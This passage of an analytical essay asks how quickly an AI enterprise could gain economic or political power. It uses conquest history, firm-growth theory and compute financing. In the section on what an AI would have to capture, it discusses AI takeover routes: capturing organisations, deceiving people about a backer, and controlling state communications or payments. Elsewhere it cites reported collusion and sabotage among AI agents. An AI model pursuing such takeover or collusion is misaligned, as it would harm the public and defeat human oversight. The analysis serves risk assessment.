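Some of the failed expeditions were as well equipped as the successful ones. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528. Only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later. In 1539 Hernando de Soto led about 600 men into what is now the south-eastern United States, where he and roughly half of them died. Soto had fought alongside Pizarro in Peru, so he had relevant experience as well as weapons, but neither he nor Narváez found an empire whose ruler he could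 seize.

Albuquerque also lost battles. In a failed attack on Calicut in January 1510, a fellow commander died and Albuquerque was badly wounded. HistoryNet describes Spain's overthrow of two land empires as an aberration in a period when European power rested mostly on ships and trading bases.

### How the East India Company became a government

The English East India Company is the clearest example of a trading firm that became a ruler without an advantage from disease. Elizabeth I granted its merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. They raised about £68,000 for the first voyage, and by the 1750s the Company's share capital was £3.2 million, which implies a doubling about every 28 years. The Company first attempted conquest in 1686, when it went to war with the Mughal Empire. It lost, and had to pay an indemnity and ask the emperor's pardon.

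By 1757 the empire was breaking up into rival states, and Bengal was one of the richest. At Plassey that June, the Company's commander, Robert Clive, led about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against an army of roughly 50,000 under Bengal's ruler, the nawab. Clive had agreed beforehand with leading bankers and Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals, to put Mir Jafar on the throne. Mir Jafar's troops stood aside, and Clive lost only about 20 men. The new nawab rewarded the Company and its officers, giving Clive £234,000.

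A later nawab rebelled, and in 1764 the Company defeated him and his allies, who included the Mughal emperor. The following year the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Clive expected 25 million rupees a year, or about £3.4 million. He expected 12.2 million rupees, or about £1.65 million, to remain after paying 6 million for soldiers and administration, 4.2 million to the nawab and 2.6 million to the emperor. The expected revenue for one year exceeded all the share capital the Company had accumulated since 1600. The Company didn't need its own tax service at first, because an Indian deputy ran the existing one until 1772.

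These taxes paid for further conquest. The Company borrowed from Indian bankers and hired professional soldiers, who were plentiful in India and valued the regular pay. It also stationed troops with neighbouring rulers and charged them for protection. Rulers who could not keep up with the payments might have to surrender land instead, and Awadh gave up about half its territory in 1801.

The Company's armies grew from roughly 20,000 men in the early 1760s to more than 150,000 in 1805. The growth compounded because each conquest helped pay for the next, but the armies took about 14 years to double. The Company did not defeat the Marathas, its main rivals in central India, until 1818, and it annexed Punjab in 1849.

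Clive's successors soon found Bengal's taxes disappointing. A famine in 1769–70 killed between one million and ten million people, depending on the estimate, yet the Company kept collecting taxes from the survivors. Military spending consumed much of the expected surplus, while the directors had raised dividends and promised the British government £400,000 a year.

In 1772 the Company could not pay its debts. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year, limited its dividends and began to supervise its rule. An act of 1784 put its political decisions under a government board. The Crown took over entirely in 1858, after a rebellion that began among the Company's Indian soldiers. Parliament had this power because the Company's charter, directors and shareholders were in Britain. A government could put similar pressure on a backed AI through its owner.

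### Capture and compounding

These conquerors gained most of their power by capture, which means taking control of an existing organisation. Even on generous assumptions, the rogue employee needed 13 years to close a 10,000-fold gap by compounding. Pizarro faced a gap at least that large in numbers of people, and took the Inca capital in 18 months. He seized the ruler whom the administration and tens of thousands of soldiers already obeyed, so he did not have to build or train them himself.

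How much a group gains then depends mainly on the size of its target. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk compared this to an epidemic, which can spread through a whole population once it passes a certain threshold. A slightly larger advantage may therefore determine whether a group gains almost nothing or an empire.

| Conqueror | Own force | Time to seize the main prize | Time to firm control |
|---|---|---|---|
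| Cortés | About 500, later 1,000 | 28 months, to August 1521 | 28 years, to 1547 |
| Pizarro | 168 | 18 months, to November 1533 | 40 years, to 1572 |
| Albuquerque | About 1,000 in a typical campaign | 5 years for Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, 1510–1515 | Did not try to take the interior |
| East India Company | About 3,000 at Plassey | 8 years, 1757–1765 | About 90 years, to 1849 |

Capturing a ruler would have gained the Spaniards much less without the organisation beneath him. In Mexico and Peru, Spanish governors replaced the old rulers and otherwise relied on native institutions, according to Washington State Magazine. Villages kept their own leaders, who delivered much the same tribute and labour as before, so the Spaniards could draw income from people most of them never met.

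Arias and Girod (2011), in *Indigenous Origins of Colonial Institutions*, tested whether Europeans colonised territories faster where native hierarchies already existed. They collected data on 454 territories in the Americas and rated each by how its native rulers had raised labour and tribute 50 years before the first European expedition. They counted the years between that expedition and the arrival of a colonial governor or mayor. The average was 22 years where the native hierarchy was strong, 89 where it was moderate and 167 where it was weak.

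Their explanation treats conquest as a bargain between colonists and native leaders. Let V be the value of everything a territory produces, a the share its leaders already collect, and c the chance that colonists can capture the leaders after defeating them. Let f be the share of output that colonists would lose by having to manage without those leaders. If the two sides divide the benefit of cooperating equally, the colonists receive

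c × (a − f/2) × V

Suppose, using invented numbers, that V is 100 and f is 0.05. If leaders in a hierarchical society collect half the output and colonists have an 80% chance of catching them, the colonists receive 38. If leaders in a looser society collect a tenth and the chance of catching them is 20%, the colonists receive 1.5. Hierarchy helps the invader in two ways in this example, because the leaders collect more and are easier to catch.

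After Arias and Girod allowed for natural resources, distance and several other factors, each step up in hierarchy still multiplied the rate of settlement by about 2.6. Their draft did not control for population, and colonists may have hurried to these regions partly because many people lived there. A governor's arrival also doesn't guarantee control. The published version, Arias and Girod (2014), focuses instead on labour and finds that colonists used local forced labour where a native administration already did so. The Maya, who had no single central government, were harder to conquer than the Aztecs or Incas, and the last independent Maya held out until the end of the seventeenth century.

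### What an AI would have to capture

To follow the same route, an AI would need an organisation whose members kept obeying after control changed hands, and allies with their own reasons to help, as Tlaxcala had. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between two groups of humans, only one of which has AI advisers. The group with advisers wins, and the advisers gradually become its real rulers. The AI would need to be good at judging whom it could persuade, threaten or betray, but it would not need revolutionary weapons.

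Appearing to represent someone powerful would also help. Cortés was disobeying the governor of Cuba, but he presented himself as the envoy of a great king, and the Aztecs could not check his claim. An AI backed by a firm or state could truthfully claim to speak for it. Without such backing, an AI would have to deceive people who could contact its supposed backer within minutes.

Modern states are harder to capture than the Aztec and Inca empires were, in several ways. Most have rules that transfer authority when a leader is captured, so officials have good reason to ignore orders from a kidnapped president. Their governments also know far more about foreign threats. In 1853 Japan's rulers knew from the Dutch that an American fleet was coming, and they kept their leader well away from its commander.

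Other states may also intervene. Iraq seized Kuwait in about two days in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that fear of such punishment is one reason takeovers are rare today.

A force with a large technological lead still needs a working organisation. In 2003 American-led forces took Baghdad in about three weeks. The occupation authority then dissolved the Iraqi army and dismissed senior members of the ruling party, losing much of the hierarchy it might have used. It soon faced an insurgency that lasted for years.

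Groups inside a government still often seize control of it. Roughly half of the several hundred coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded. In Libya in 1969, about 70 officers and soldiers, mostly from the army's signal corps, overthrew the king. People inside a government can issue orders that look legitimate and interrupt their opponents' orders. An AI that ran a government's communications or payments could have a similar advantage.

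Past conquerors also depended on large numbers of people who could refuse to cooperate. Cortés's allies went home in June 1521, and many of the East India Company's soldiers rebelled in 1857. If a state replaced most of its soldiers and officials with AI systems, it would lose much of the protection that comes from people being able to refuse. Whoever controlled those systems, whether a president, an intruder or the AI itself, could take over most of the state without persuading the people who used to run it.

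## Managers and coordination

Conquerors who capture a working administration get its trained officials too. A business that grows on its own has to train people, and the economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that this limits how fast it can expand, even if it has plenty of money and customers. Anyone who holds a trained AI model can copy it in minutes, so AI may change this limit more than any other.

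### Penrose's limit on speed

Penrose saw a firm's managers as a team. They plan each new branch or product, and she thought they must "at least know and approve" everything the firm does, even if they don't control every detail. To do this, they need to know the firm and one another. Tan and Mahoney (2007) explain in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries* that this knowledge is too complex to write in a manual. A firm can hire a talented outsider within weeks, but the outsider becomes fully useful only after working alongside people who already know how things are done.

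Those people also have to run the existing business. Let s be the share of experienced managers' time that running it leaves free, and let h be the share of one manager's year that it takes to train one recruit. The management team can then grow in a year by at most

s/h

Suppose a firm has 100 experienced managers who spend 80% of their time running the business, and training each recruit takes 40% of one manager's year. The managers' remaining time is enough to train 50 recruits a year, so the firm can grow by 50% a year and double in about 20 months.

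If the firm hires 100 recruits instead, they get only half the training they need. A year later the business is twice as large and needs the work of 160 managers, but its 100 experienced managers and 100 half-trained ones together do the work of perhaps 150. Nobody has time to train anyone new, so growth stops. The tendency of a firm to grow more slowly after a period of fast growth is called the Penrose effect.

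Penrose's argument implies a limit on how fast a firm can grow, but not on how large it can eventually become. Recruits gain experience, and tasks that once needed a lot of thought become routine, which frees managers to plan further expansion. In the example, a patient firm could keep growing by 50% a year for as long as it had customers.

### The costs of haste and hierarchy

Thirty years later, in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool (1989) argued more generally that some things, such as skills and reputations, cost a firm more in total if it builds them faster. Dierickx and Cool called these extra costs time-compression diseconomies. For example, a business student who works twice as hard for one year will not learn as much as in two years at the normal pace.

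Suppose, for example, that what a firm learns in a year is proportional to the square root of its effort that year. Two years with one unit of effort each produce two units of knowledge. Learning the same amount in one year takes four units of effort, so halving the time doubles the total effort.

Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, examined how a firm's size affects managers' control over it. One manager can supervise only a few people, so a larger firm needs more layers of management. Orders and reports lose accuracy as they pass between layers, and people at every layer have their own aims. If each layer carries out 90% of what it is told, then after five layers 59% (0.9⁵) of the original order is carried out.

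If every manager supervises seven people, the fifth layer below the top contains 16,807 workers. With a 59% success rate, they do as much as 9,924 workers who follow the original orders perfectly. On these assumptions, output per worker falls by about 3.7% each time the workforce doubles. A $1 million business would need 20 doublings to reach 1% of world output, by which point output per worker would have fallen by about 53%. Roughly one more doubling would make up for the loss.

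Loss of control would therefore do little to slow sales growth, but it could soon wipe out profits. If growth brought no savings, a firm's initial 20% profit margin would shrink to zero after about six doublings in size. Real firms do save money as they grow, and they also adapt, for example by splitting into divisions that need fewer orders from the top.

### Tests of the Penrose effect

Tan and Mahoney studied 118 investments that 92 Japanese manufacturers made in 79 American industries between 1978 and 1990. On average, an investment's workforce grew 186% in its first three years and 47% in the next three, but new factories naturally grow fastest at the start. The fastest starters did not, on average, slow down the most, which is a better test than the overall slowdown.

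American operations that grew fast at first slowed down later if the parent company had sent them few Japanese managers and staff, known as expatriates. Tan and Mahoney estimate that an operation that grew by 100 percentage points more than another in the first three years would grow about 3 points less than the other in the next three years if neither had any expatriates. If expatriates made up a fifth of the staff in both, the faster starter would grow about 10 points more.

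Fast starters also slowed down in unpredictable markets, where learning from experience is harder. They did better if the parent firm had a long history at home, perhaps because it had developed routines that its American staff could copy. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 118 cases, and the evidence about expatriates weakened when Tan and Mahoney tested all the factors together.

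Their earlier paper, *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* (2005), found that fast growth led to slower growth later in industries that relied heavily on knowledge that is hard to write down, and in highly globalised or unionised ones. Other researchers had found that American chains grew faster by franchising than by opening their own outlets. Franchisees run their shops themselves, so the chain needs fewer managers.

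*Organic and Acquisitive Growth* (Lockett, Wiklund and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a much larger scale, using 11,525 Swedish firms from 1987 to 1996. *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 144,705 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2019. Both studies measured growth by the number of employees and separated organic growth (a firm's own hiring) from growth by buying other firms. They compared each firm's growth in a given year with its own average to remove lasting differences between firms.

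Both found that firms grew more slowly after a year of fast organic growth. The table shows how a firm's organic growth changed when its growth the year before was 10 percentage points higher.

| Firms | Number of firms | Change in growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, all | 11,525 | −1.0 |
| Netherlands, all | 144,705 | −4.4 |
| Netherlands, fewer than 11 employees | 97,396 | −5.0 |
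| Netherlands, 11 or more employees | 58,669 | −3.0 |
| Netherlands, under 8 years old | 99,168 | −5.4 |
| Netherlands, 8 years or older | 70,376 | −4.3 |
| Netherlands, high-growth | 16,203 | −4.1 |

High-growth firms are those that started with at least 10 employees and grew by at least 20% a year, in staff or sales, for three years in a row. The effect was almost as strong for them as for other firms, so a firm can be subject to it and still grow quickly. In the Netherlands the effect faded with time. Growth four years earlier mattered about a ninth as much as growth in the previous year.

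Part of the measured effect may be a statistical artefact. An unusually good year raises the firm's average, so the following year looks worse against it even if nothing has slowed down. In the simplest version of this method, firms with random growth and T years of data would show an effect of −1/T. With five years of data, 10 extra points of growth would seem to reduce the next year's growth by 2 points. The Swedish data had about nine observations per firm and the Dutch data about four, which could explain some of the difference between the two countries. Both teams also controlled for firm size and other factors, so the exact bias is hard to work out.

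In *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory*, an earlier version of the Swedish study, Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson (2007) used a method that corrects for this artefact. Because Penrose's theory is about growing firms, they kept only the 6,433 firms that had grown over the whole period. In years when these firms grew, 10 extra points of growth the year before reduced their growth by 7 points. In years when the firms did not grow, they found almost no effect. For all years together, the estimated reduction was 6.3 points, with a standard error of 4.2, so there may have been no effect. The 7-point result is also less convincing than it looks, because they selected those years by growth, the outcome they were trying to explain.

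A real slowdown may have causes other than a shortage of managers. Lockett and colleagues thought that firms also use up the easiest opportunities first, and that managers who have refined one way of working find it hard to look for other ways. Penrose had assumed that opportunities were unlimited, an assumption that was more plausible for the manufacturers she observed in the 1950s. The economist Paul Geroski doubted that the cost of absorbing new staff had much visible effect on growth.

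If a lack of opportunities causes the slowdown, more managers would do little to prevent it. The expatriate results are the best evidence that managers matter, because expatriates add experience without adding customers, but these results come from the smallest sample. Employment is also a poor measure of growth for firms that can increase sales without hiring many more staff. Anthropic's revenue doubled every few months under human managers.

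### Copying instead of hiring

A firm that copies a trained AI doesn't have to train each new manager separately. The copy has the same weights as the original, so it has the same skills, including those nobody could write down in a manual. It can also read the original's notes about the firm. In the earlier example, cutting the time to train each recruit from 40% to 4% of a manager's year would raise maximum growth from 50% to 500% a year, so the management team could double in under five months instead of 20.

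Japanese expatriates are the closest human equivalent to an AI that can copy itself. They bring the parent firm's experience to offices that lack it, but they leave a gap at home, and their number is limited. An AI could send a copy to each new office while the original stayed at headquarters. The firm could run only as many copies as its computers allowed.

An AI still has to gain experience before anyone can copy that experience. A thousand copies could test a thousand sales methods at once and combine their results, but they would have to wait until December to learn how a product sells at Christmas. Copying would help least in businesses where results take years, such as drug development and long-term lending.

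Users can pay extra to make an AI think faster. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the normal price. A human manager can't work 2.5 times as fast at any price. The AI's time-compression cost is also mild, since finishing in 40% of the time would cost 2.5 times as much under the square-root rule above.

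Copies may also share blind spots. Chen, Kang and Butler (2018), in *How does top management team composition matter for continual growth?*, studied listed manufacturers in Taiwan and found that the Penrose effect was more likely in firms whose top managers had similar education, jobs and time on the team. A management team of copies of one model would be less diverse than any of these teams, unless the firm gave the copies different training or instructions.

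### Would copies obey better?

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that copies of one AI could avoid much of the loss of control that large human organisations suffer. Human employees want promotions, easier work or bigger departments, so their managers have to watch and reward them. Copies that all wanted the same outcome would need much less supervision. If each layer carried out 99% of its instructions instead of 90%, five layers together would carry out 95% of the original instructions instead of 59%. If each AI could supervise 100 others instead of seven, the organisation would also need fewer layers.

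But copies of a model don't necessarily share its aims in practice. Copies working on different projects may compete if each wants its own project to succeed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, sabotage and failures of coordination in experiments with groups of Claude agents, AI systems that carry out tasks largely by themselves.

Anthropic's researchers also found that agents already work together efficiently when one uses another like a tool, giving it a clear request and getting back a definite result. They have more trouble working as long-lived equals with their own goals and nobody in charge. A growing business needs both kinds of cooperation. One agent can ask another to check an invoice, but a sales department and a factory have to negotiate with each other for years.

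Shared goals don't remove the part of Williamson's problem that comes from passing information along. Agents with identical aims can still misunderstand a request or work from outdated information.

### When more agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising the work. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

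Teams spend part of their effort on messages, and each message leaves out some of what the sender knows. In Kim and colleagues' tests, errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, compared with about fourfold under a coordinator. Teams also stopped helping much once a single agent could do about 45% of a task. Current models are much better than the ones in these tests, so the exact figures are out of date. Better models make fewer errors in teams, but a team also adds less to what one of them can do alone on a given task.

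Agents working together can also duplicate work. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers did 90% better than a single agent on its internal research test. But the multi-agent system used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as much. An early version started 50 helpers for simple questions, and helpers with vague instructions sometimes ran the same searches. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identifies 14 types of failure, including agents repeating finished steps, withholding information or stopping before checking the result.

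Larger teams have since completed much harder work. In September 2026, dozens of agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a result about whole numbers that Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the agents worked largely by themselves for 11 days, proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language for proofs that computers can check.

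Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported that a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the result with general tools and a shared database. Anthropic said the new proof took 30 hours, nearly nine times as fast as the first. If the September team had 50 agents, the later team was 20 times as large and used over twice as many agent-hours. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of team size, because the later agents also ran on a newer and faster model, and a complete proof already existed.

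Formal proofs are unusually well suited to large teams. Each intermediate theorem is a clearly defined task, many agents can work on different theorems at once, and the proof checker Lean rejects a faulty proof before anyone builds on it. A business has no such checker for a marketing plan or a hiring decision, and may discover a mistake only after losing money.

Steps that have to happen in order limit the gain from any team, however good its members are. If a share q of a job can't be divided, N agents can finish it at most

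1 / [q + (1 − q)/N]

times as fast as one agent. When q is 5%, 50 agents are 14.5 times as fast and 1,000 agents are 19.6 times as fast. No number of agents can do better than 20 times. A firm could still use the other agents on separate jobs, so this limits how quickly it can finish one project more than how many projects it can run.

Even that gain can disappear if every agent has to communicate with every other. A group of 50 has 1,225 possible pairs, while a group of 1,000 has 499,500. A shared database needs only one connection per agent, but someone still has to keep it accurate, and an error can mislead the whole team at once.

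### The human share

Most businesses would still need some people to manage staff, negotiate with suppliers or take legal responsibility. Suppose AI copies took over 90% of management in the earlier example, and experienced people had to do the rest. The firm's 100 human managers could then run a business ten times as large, so the firm could grow tenfold, or by 3.3 doublings, as fast as copying allowed. After that it would need more human managers, who take as long to train as before, and growth would again be limited to 50% a year. To keep growing faster than that, the firm would have to keep reducing the share of work that needs people.

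Penrose thought managers must know and approve what their firm does, and the owner of a backed AI may want the same. If the owner reads every contract, the AI can sign only as many as one person can read. Delegating more lets the business grow faster, but the owner then knows less about what it is doing. An unbacked AI needs nobody's approval, but its human helpers still have to learn their jobs, and any of them could inform on it.

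Buying another company brings in experienced staff, but combining two firms also takes time. Lockett and colleagues found that Swedish firms grew faster organically after an acquisition. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues found that Dutch firms grew slightly more slowly at first, and that the benefits appeared only after two to four years, with profits improving only in the fourth. Acquisitions helped most when the two businesses were moderately related, since very similar firms offer few new opportunities and very different ones are hard to combine.

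Lucini-Paioni and colleagues expect AI to ease the shortage of managers and make it easier to combine firms. Earlier technology seems to have helped less than hoped, since the Penrose effect was still present in the Netherlands in the 2010s, after email and business software had become common. They suggest that better technology did make growth easier to manage, but that tougher competition left firms with fewer opportunities to grow.

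## Capital, factories and computers take time

A firm can copy a trained AI in minutes, but every copy needs a computer to run on, and someone has to pay for the computer and build a place to put it. Most other products have similar requirements, so even a business that could sell everything it made can grow only as fast as it finds money and builds equipment.

### Growing on profits alone

Suppose a firm has yearly sales of S, keeps a profit of m on each dollar, and needs k dollars of capital for each extra dollar of yearly sales. One year's profit is mS, which pays for mS/k of extra sales. Dividing by S gives the fastest rate at which the firm can grow without outside money:

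m/k

With a 20% margin and $0.50 of capital per extra dollar of sales, the firm can grow 40% a year and double in about 25 months. To triple its sales in a year, it must add $2 of sales for every dollar it has now, which takes $1 of capital. Its profits supply $0.20, so it has to raise the other $0.80 from outside.

The table keeps the 20% margin and varies the capital. A consultancy might be in the first row, a manufacturer in the second and an electricity company in the third, though the figures are only illustrative.

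| Capital per extra $1 of yearly sales | Growth from profits alone | Doubling time | Outside money needed to triple in a year, per $1 of current sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 400% a year | 5 months | None |
| $0.50 | 40% a year | 25 months | $0.80 |
| $2.00 | 10% a year | 7.3 years | $3.80 |

An edge usually raises m, which doesn't help much in the last row. Even an electricity company that kept 60% of its sales as profit could grow only 30% a year.

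*How Fast Can Your Company Afford to Grow?* (Churchill and Mullins, 2001) takes into account how long a firm waits to get its money back. If a dealer buys goods for $0.80, sells them for $1 and receives the money 73 days after paying for them, its cash grows by a quarter in each cycle. With five cycles a year, the cash roughly triples. If the wait were half as long, the cash would grow about ninefold in a year. An AI could shorten the wait by sending invoices instantly and picking customers who pay promptly, but it couldn't make container ships cross the ocean faster.

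### What investors want in return

Selling shares lets a firm grow faster than m/k, but the founders give up part of the company each time. Suppose the firm in the second row triples its sales every year, and investors value it at four times its current sales before they put money in. To raise $0.80 per dollar of current sales, it would have to sell a sixth of the company each year. After four years, a founder who started with all the shares would hold 48%.

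A high valuation makes outside money much cheaper, though few companies could get the terms Anthropic did. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, about 20 times its run rate, so the new investors received less than 7% of the company. It raised a further $91.6 billion in its November listing and about $26.0 billion from suppliers such as Nvidia, Google and Broadcom (Anthropic, 2026). The suppliers' shares carry no votes, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders kept their majority on general shareholder votes, although an independent trust can choose most of the directors.

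Investors also want information. Anthropic had to publish a 318-page prospectus, which revealed to its rivals what it spends on computing. It also had to disclose that its models might soon speed up the company's research enough to meet a threshold in its safety policy, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Such disclosures would make it difficult for an AI to raise money this way while hiding its plans.

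Anthropic's suppliers may learn even more than its shareholders do. Anthropic rents computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have invested in it and compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a warning in the prospectus that these companies could put their own computing needs first. They could also use what they learn about Anthropic's business to plan their own.

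### When money was nearly no object

American arms production in the Second World War shows how fast manufacturing can grow when neither money nor demand limits it. The government paid for most of the new factories and promised to buy what they made. In early 1942 it also stopped private car production, which freed workers, steel and machine tools. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled every year on average. The total weight of aircraft built grew even faster, because later production included many more heavy bombers. By 1944, however, the number built was rising only about 12% a year.

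These conditions were close to ideal for a manufacturer, especially since the country began with millions of unemployed people. Even so, the number of aircraft grew only about as fast as ByteDance's revenue.

The Ford Motor Company started building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in April 1941 and planned to turn out one four-engined B-24 an hour. The first bomber left the line 17 months later, in September 1942, and only a few dozen followed by the end of the year. Ford had made costly steel dies to stamp out identical parts, as it did for cars, but the army kept changing the design, so Ford had to keep altering its tools. Ford also struggled to keep workers, partly because there was little housing nearby. Willow Run approached its planned pace only in 1944, when it finished more than 400 bombers in its best month.

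Shipyards improved much faster on the Liberty ship, a plain cargo vessel with a standard design. The first, the *Patrick Henry*, took eight months from keel-laying in April 1941 to delivery that December. By 1943 a typical ship took about six weeks. The yards had learned to weld large sections in workshops and lift them into place, instead of riveting hulls plate by plate. In November 1942 a Californian yard launched a ship less than five days after laying its keel, but it did this for publicity, using sections prepared in advance, and no yard kept up that pace.

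Practice explains only part of this improvement. The economist Peter Thompson later found that the yards had invested far more in equipment during the programme than earlier researchers had assumed, and that some of the speed came from lower quality. Some hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two. The ships also used an old-fashioned steam engine because the navy needed the modern turbines, and more money would not have produced extra turbines in time.

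Most large projects take longer than their planners promise. Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer, has collected data on 16,000 projects in 136 countries. Mauboussin and Callahan report that 47.9% of them finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and only 0.5% did both and delivered the expected benefits. More than four in five of the projects that finished on budget were therefore late.

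These figures compare results with promises, so they partly measure optimism. Sponsors who need approval for a project have a reason to promise too much, and an AI might forecast the delays more honestly without shortening any of them. Projects can also be late because they need several things at once. A data centre can't open until it has a building, chips, a power connection and permits. If each has an independent 80% chance of being on time, there is only a 41% chance that all four will be.

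### Ordering computers before the customers arrive

Anthropic buys computing 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. That is about as long as Ford waited for its first bomber. The company therefore has to order for the sales it expects by the time the computers arrive. If sales double every D months, delivery takes L months and computing needs grow in step with sales, the order has to cover

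2^(L/D)

times what the company needs today. At the third quarter's doubling time of 5.4 months, an 18-month wait means ordering for ten times today's needs. If sales then double only every nine months, as Anthropic's run rate did between July and October, the company will need four times as much as today and will have ordered two and a half times too much.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this problem in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could have ordered enough computing to match. But if it did so and revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year, still faster than at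 almost any company in history, it would reach only $250 billion.

A firm that cared only about its average profit would take more risk than this. Suppose each dollar of computing brings in two dollars if customers use it and nothing if they don't. The firm should then keep ordering until the chance of selling the next unit falls to one half. In December 2025 Amodei said Anthropic planned around a much more pessimistic case, near the 10th percentile of possible growth, so that it could still pay its bills if demand was weak (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). Planning this cautiously leads to a shortage of computers when growth is good. According to Anthropic's prospectus, demand has consistently exceeded the computing available.

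The shortage became expensive in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments. Anthropic said this computing cost significantly more than similar computing under its multi-year contracts. The table combines Anthropic's accounts with calculations from *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
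|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | $5.56 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Computing cost per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the short-term computing and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. If computing had still cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue, the company would have made a profit of about $1.1 billion. Without the donation charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion even with the actual computing bill, so computing was a large part of the problem but would not have caused a loss by itself.

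Computers may not have been the binding limit on sales that quarter either, since computing costs rose 77% while revenue rose 47%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slower growth partly to models that had become less attractive relative to competitors' models. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue growth by about $600 million.

Cash was clearly not Anthropic's constraint. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. On 30 September it could draw on $146.6 billion, including a credit line. Money could buy computers at short notice, but only at a high price, and it could not make an unfinished data centre open sooner.

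To avoid another shortage, Anthropic has signed long contracts. It reported total commitments of about $895.4 billion in its filing of 2 November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and raised the figure to $900.9 billion in a filing eight days later. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's level. The payments come to $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and the rest run until 2045.

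Anthropic's customers have committed to far less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had yet to earn.

Some of the commitments are less firm than the total suggests. Cape Fear Advisors found that about $213.8 billion is in contracts that either allow termination or depend on a partner first obtaining financing, buildings or official approval. These terms give Anthropic some room to cut back if demand falls, but some of the computers may arrive late or never.

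Anthropic has also started to secure buildings and power early and choose the chips later, when it will know more about demand. It pays little of the construction cost itself. In the first half of 2026 it spent only $482 million on property and equipment, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin. Renting makes k very small for Anthropic, although its landlords and suppliers still have to find the capital. They can borrow it because Anthropic has promised to pay them, for 20 years under some power and data-centre contracts.

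### What faster thinking would shorten

Much of the work on a factory or data centre is thinking, such as designing the building, planning deliveries, drafting contracts and writing control software. Suppose a project spends six months on this work and then another 18 months on permits, construction and power. An AI that worked 100 times as fast as people would finish the first six months' work in under two days, but the project would still take about 18 months, down from 24.

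Better thinking might shorten construction as well. The Liberty shipyards needed about two years of practice to cut their building time by four fifths, and an AI might have started with something close to their final method. It could also test many designs in simulation, which would help most with standard parts that a firm builds repeatedly. But concrete would still need to harden, and some faults appear only when a real machine runs.

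Other delays depend on people outside the firm. An AI could prepare a permit application in an hour, but officials and neighbours would read it at their own pace. A power connection may have to wait for new lines or for equipment that other customers ordered first. Lenders take time to trust a borrower because they rely on its record of repayment. Anyone financing a power station for 20 years wants evidence that the tenant will keep paying, and an AI can't replace a payment record with an excellent business plan.

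An AI without an owner whose credit record it could use to borrow would probably have to pay in advance and rent computing month to month. Short-term computing was expensive even for Anthropic, which could easily afford a long contract.

Faster thinking helps most when it gets more out of existing machines, because improved software can run on them the same day. Anthropic's computing costs fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, so each dollar of computing supported nearly three times as much revenue. Part of this gain came from spreading research costs over more sales, but it still shows that revenue can grow much faster than the supply of computers for a while.

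A small AI business could grow considerably before anything new had to be built for it. At Anthropic's third-quarter ratio of 58 cents of computing per dollar of revenue, a business with $1 billion of revenue would need about $580 million of computing a year, less than Anthropic spent in six days. It could rent that much from existing data centres.

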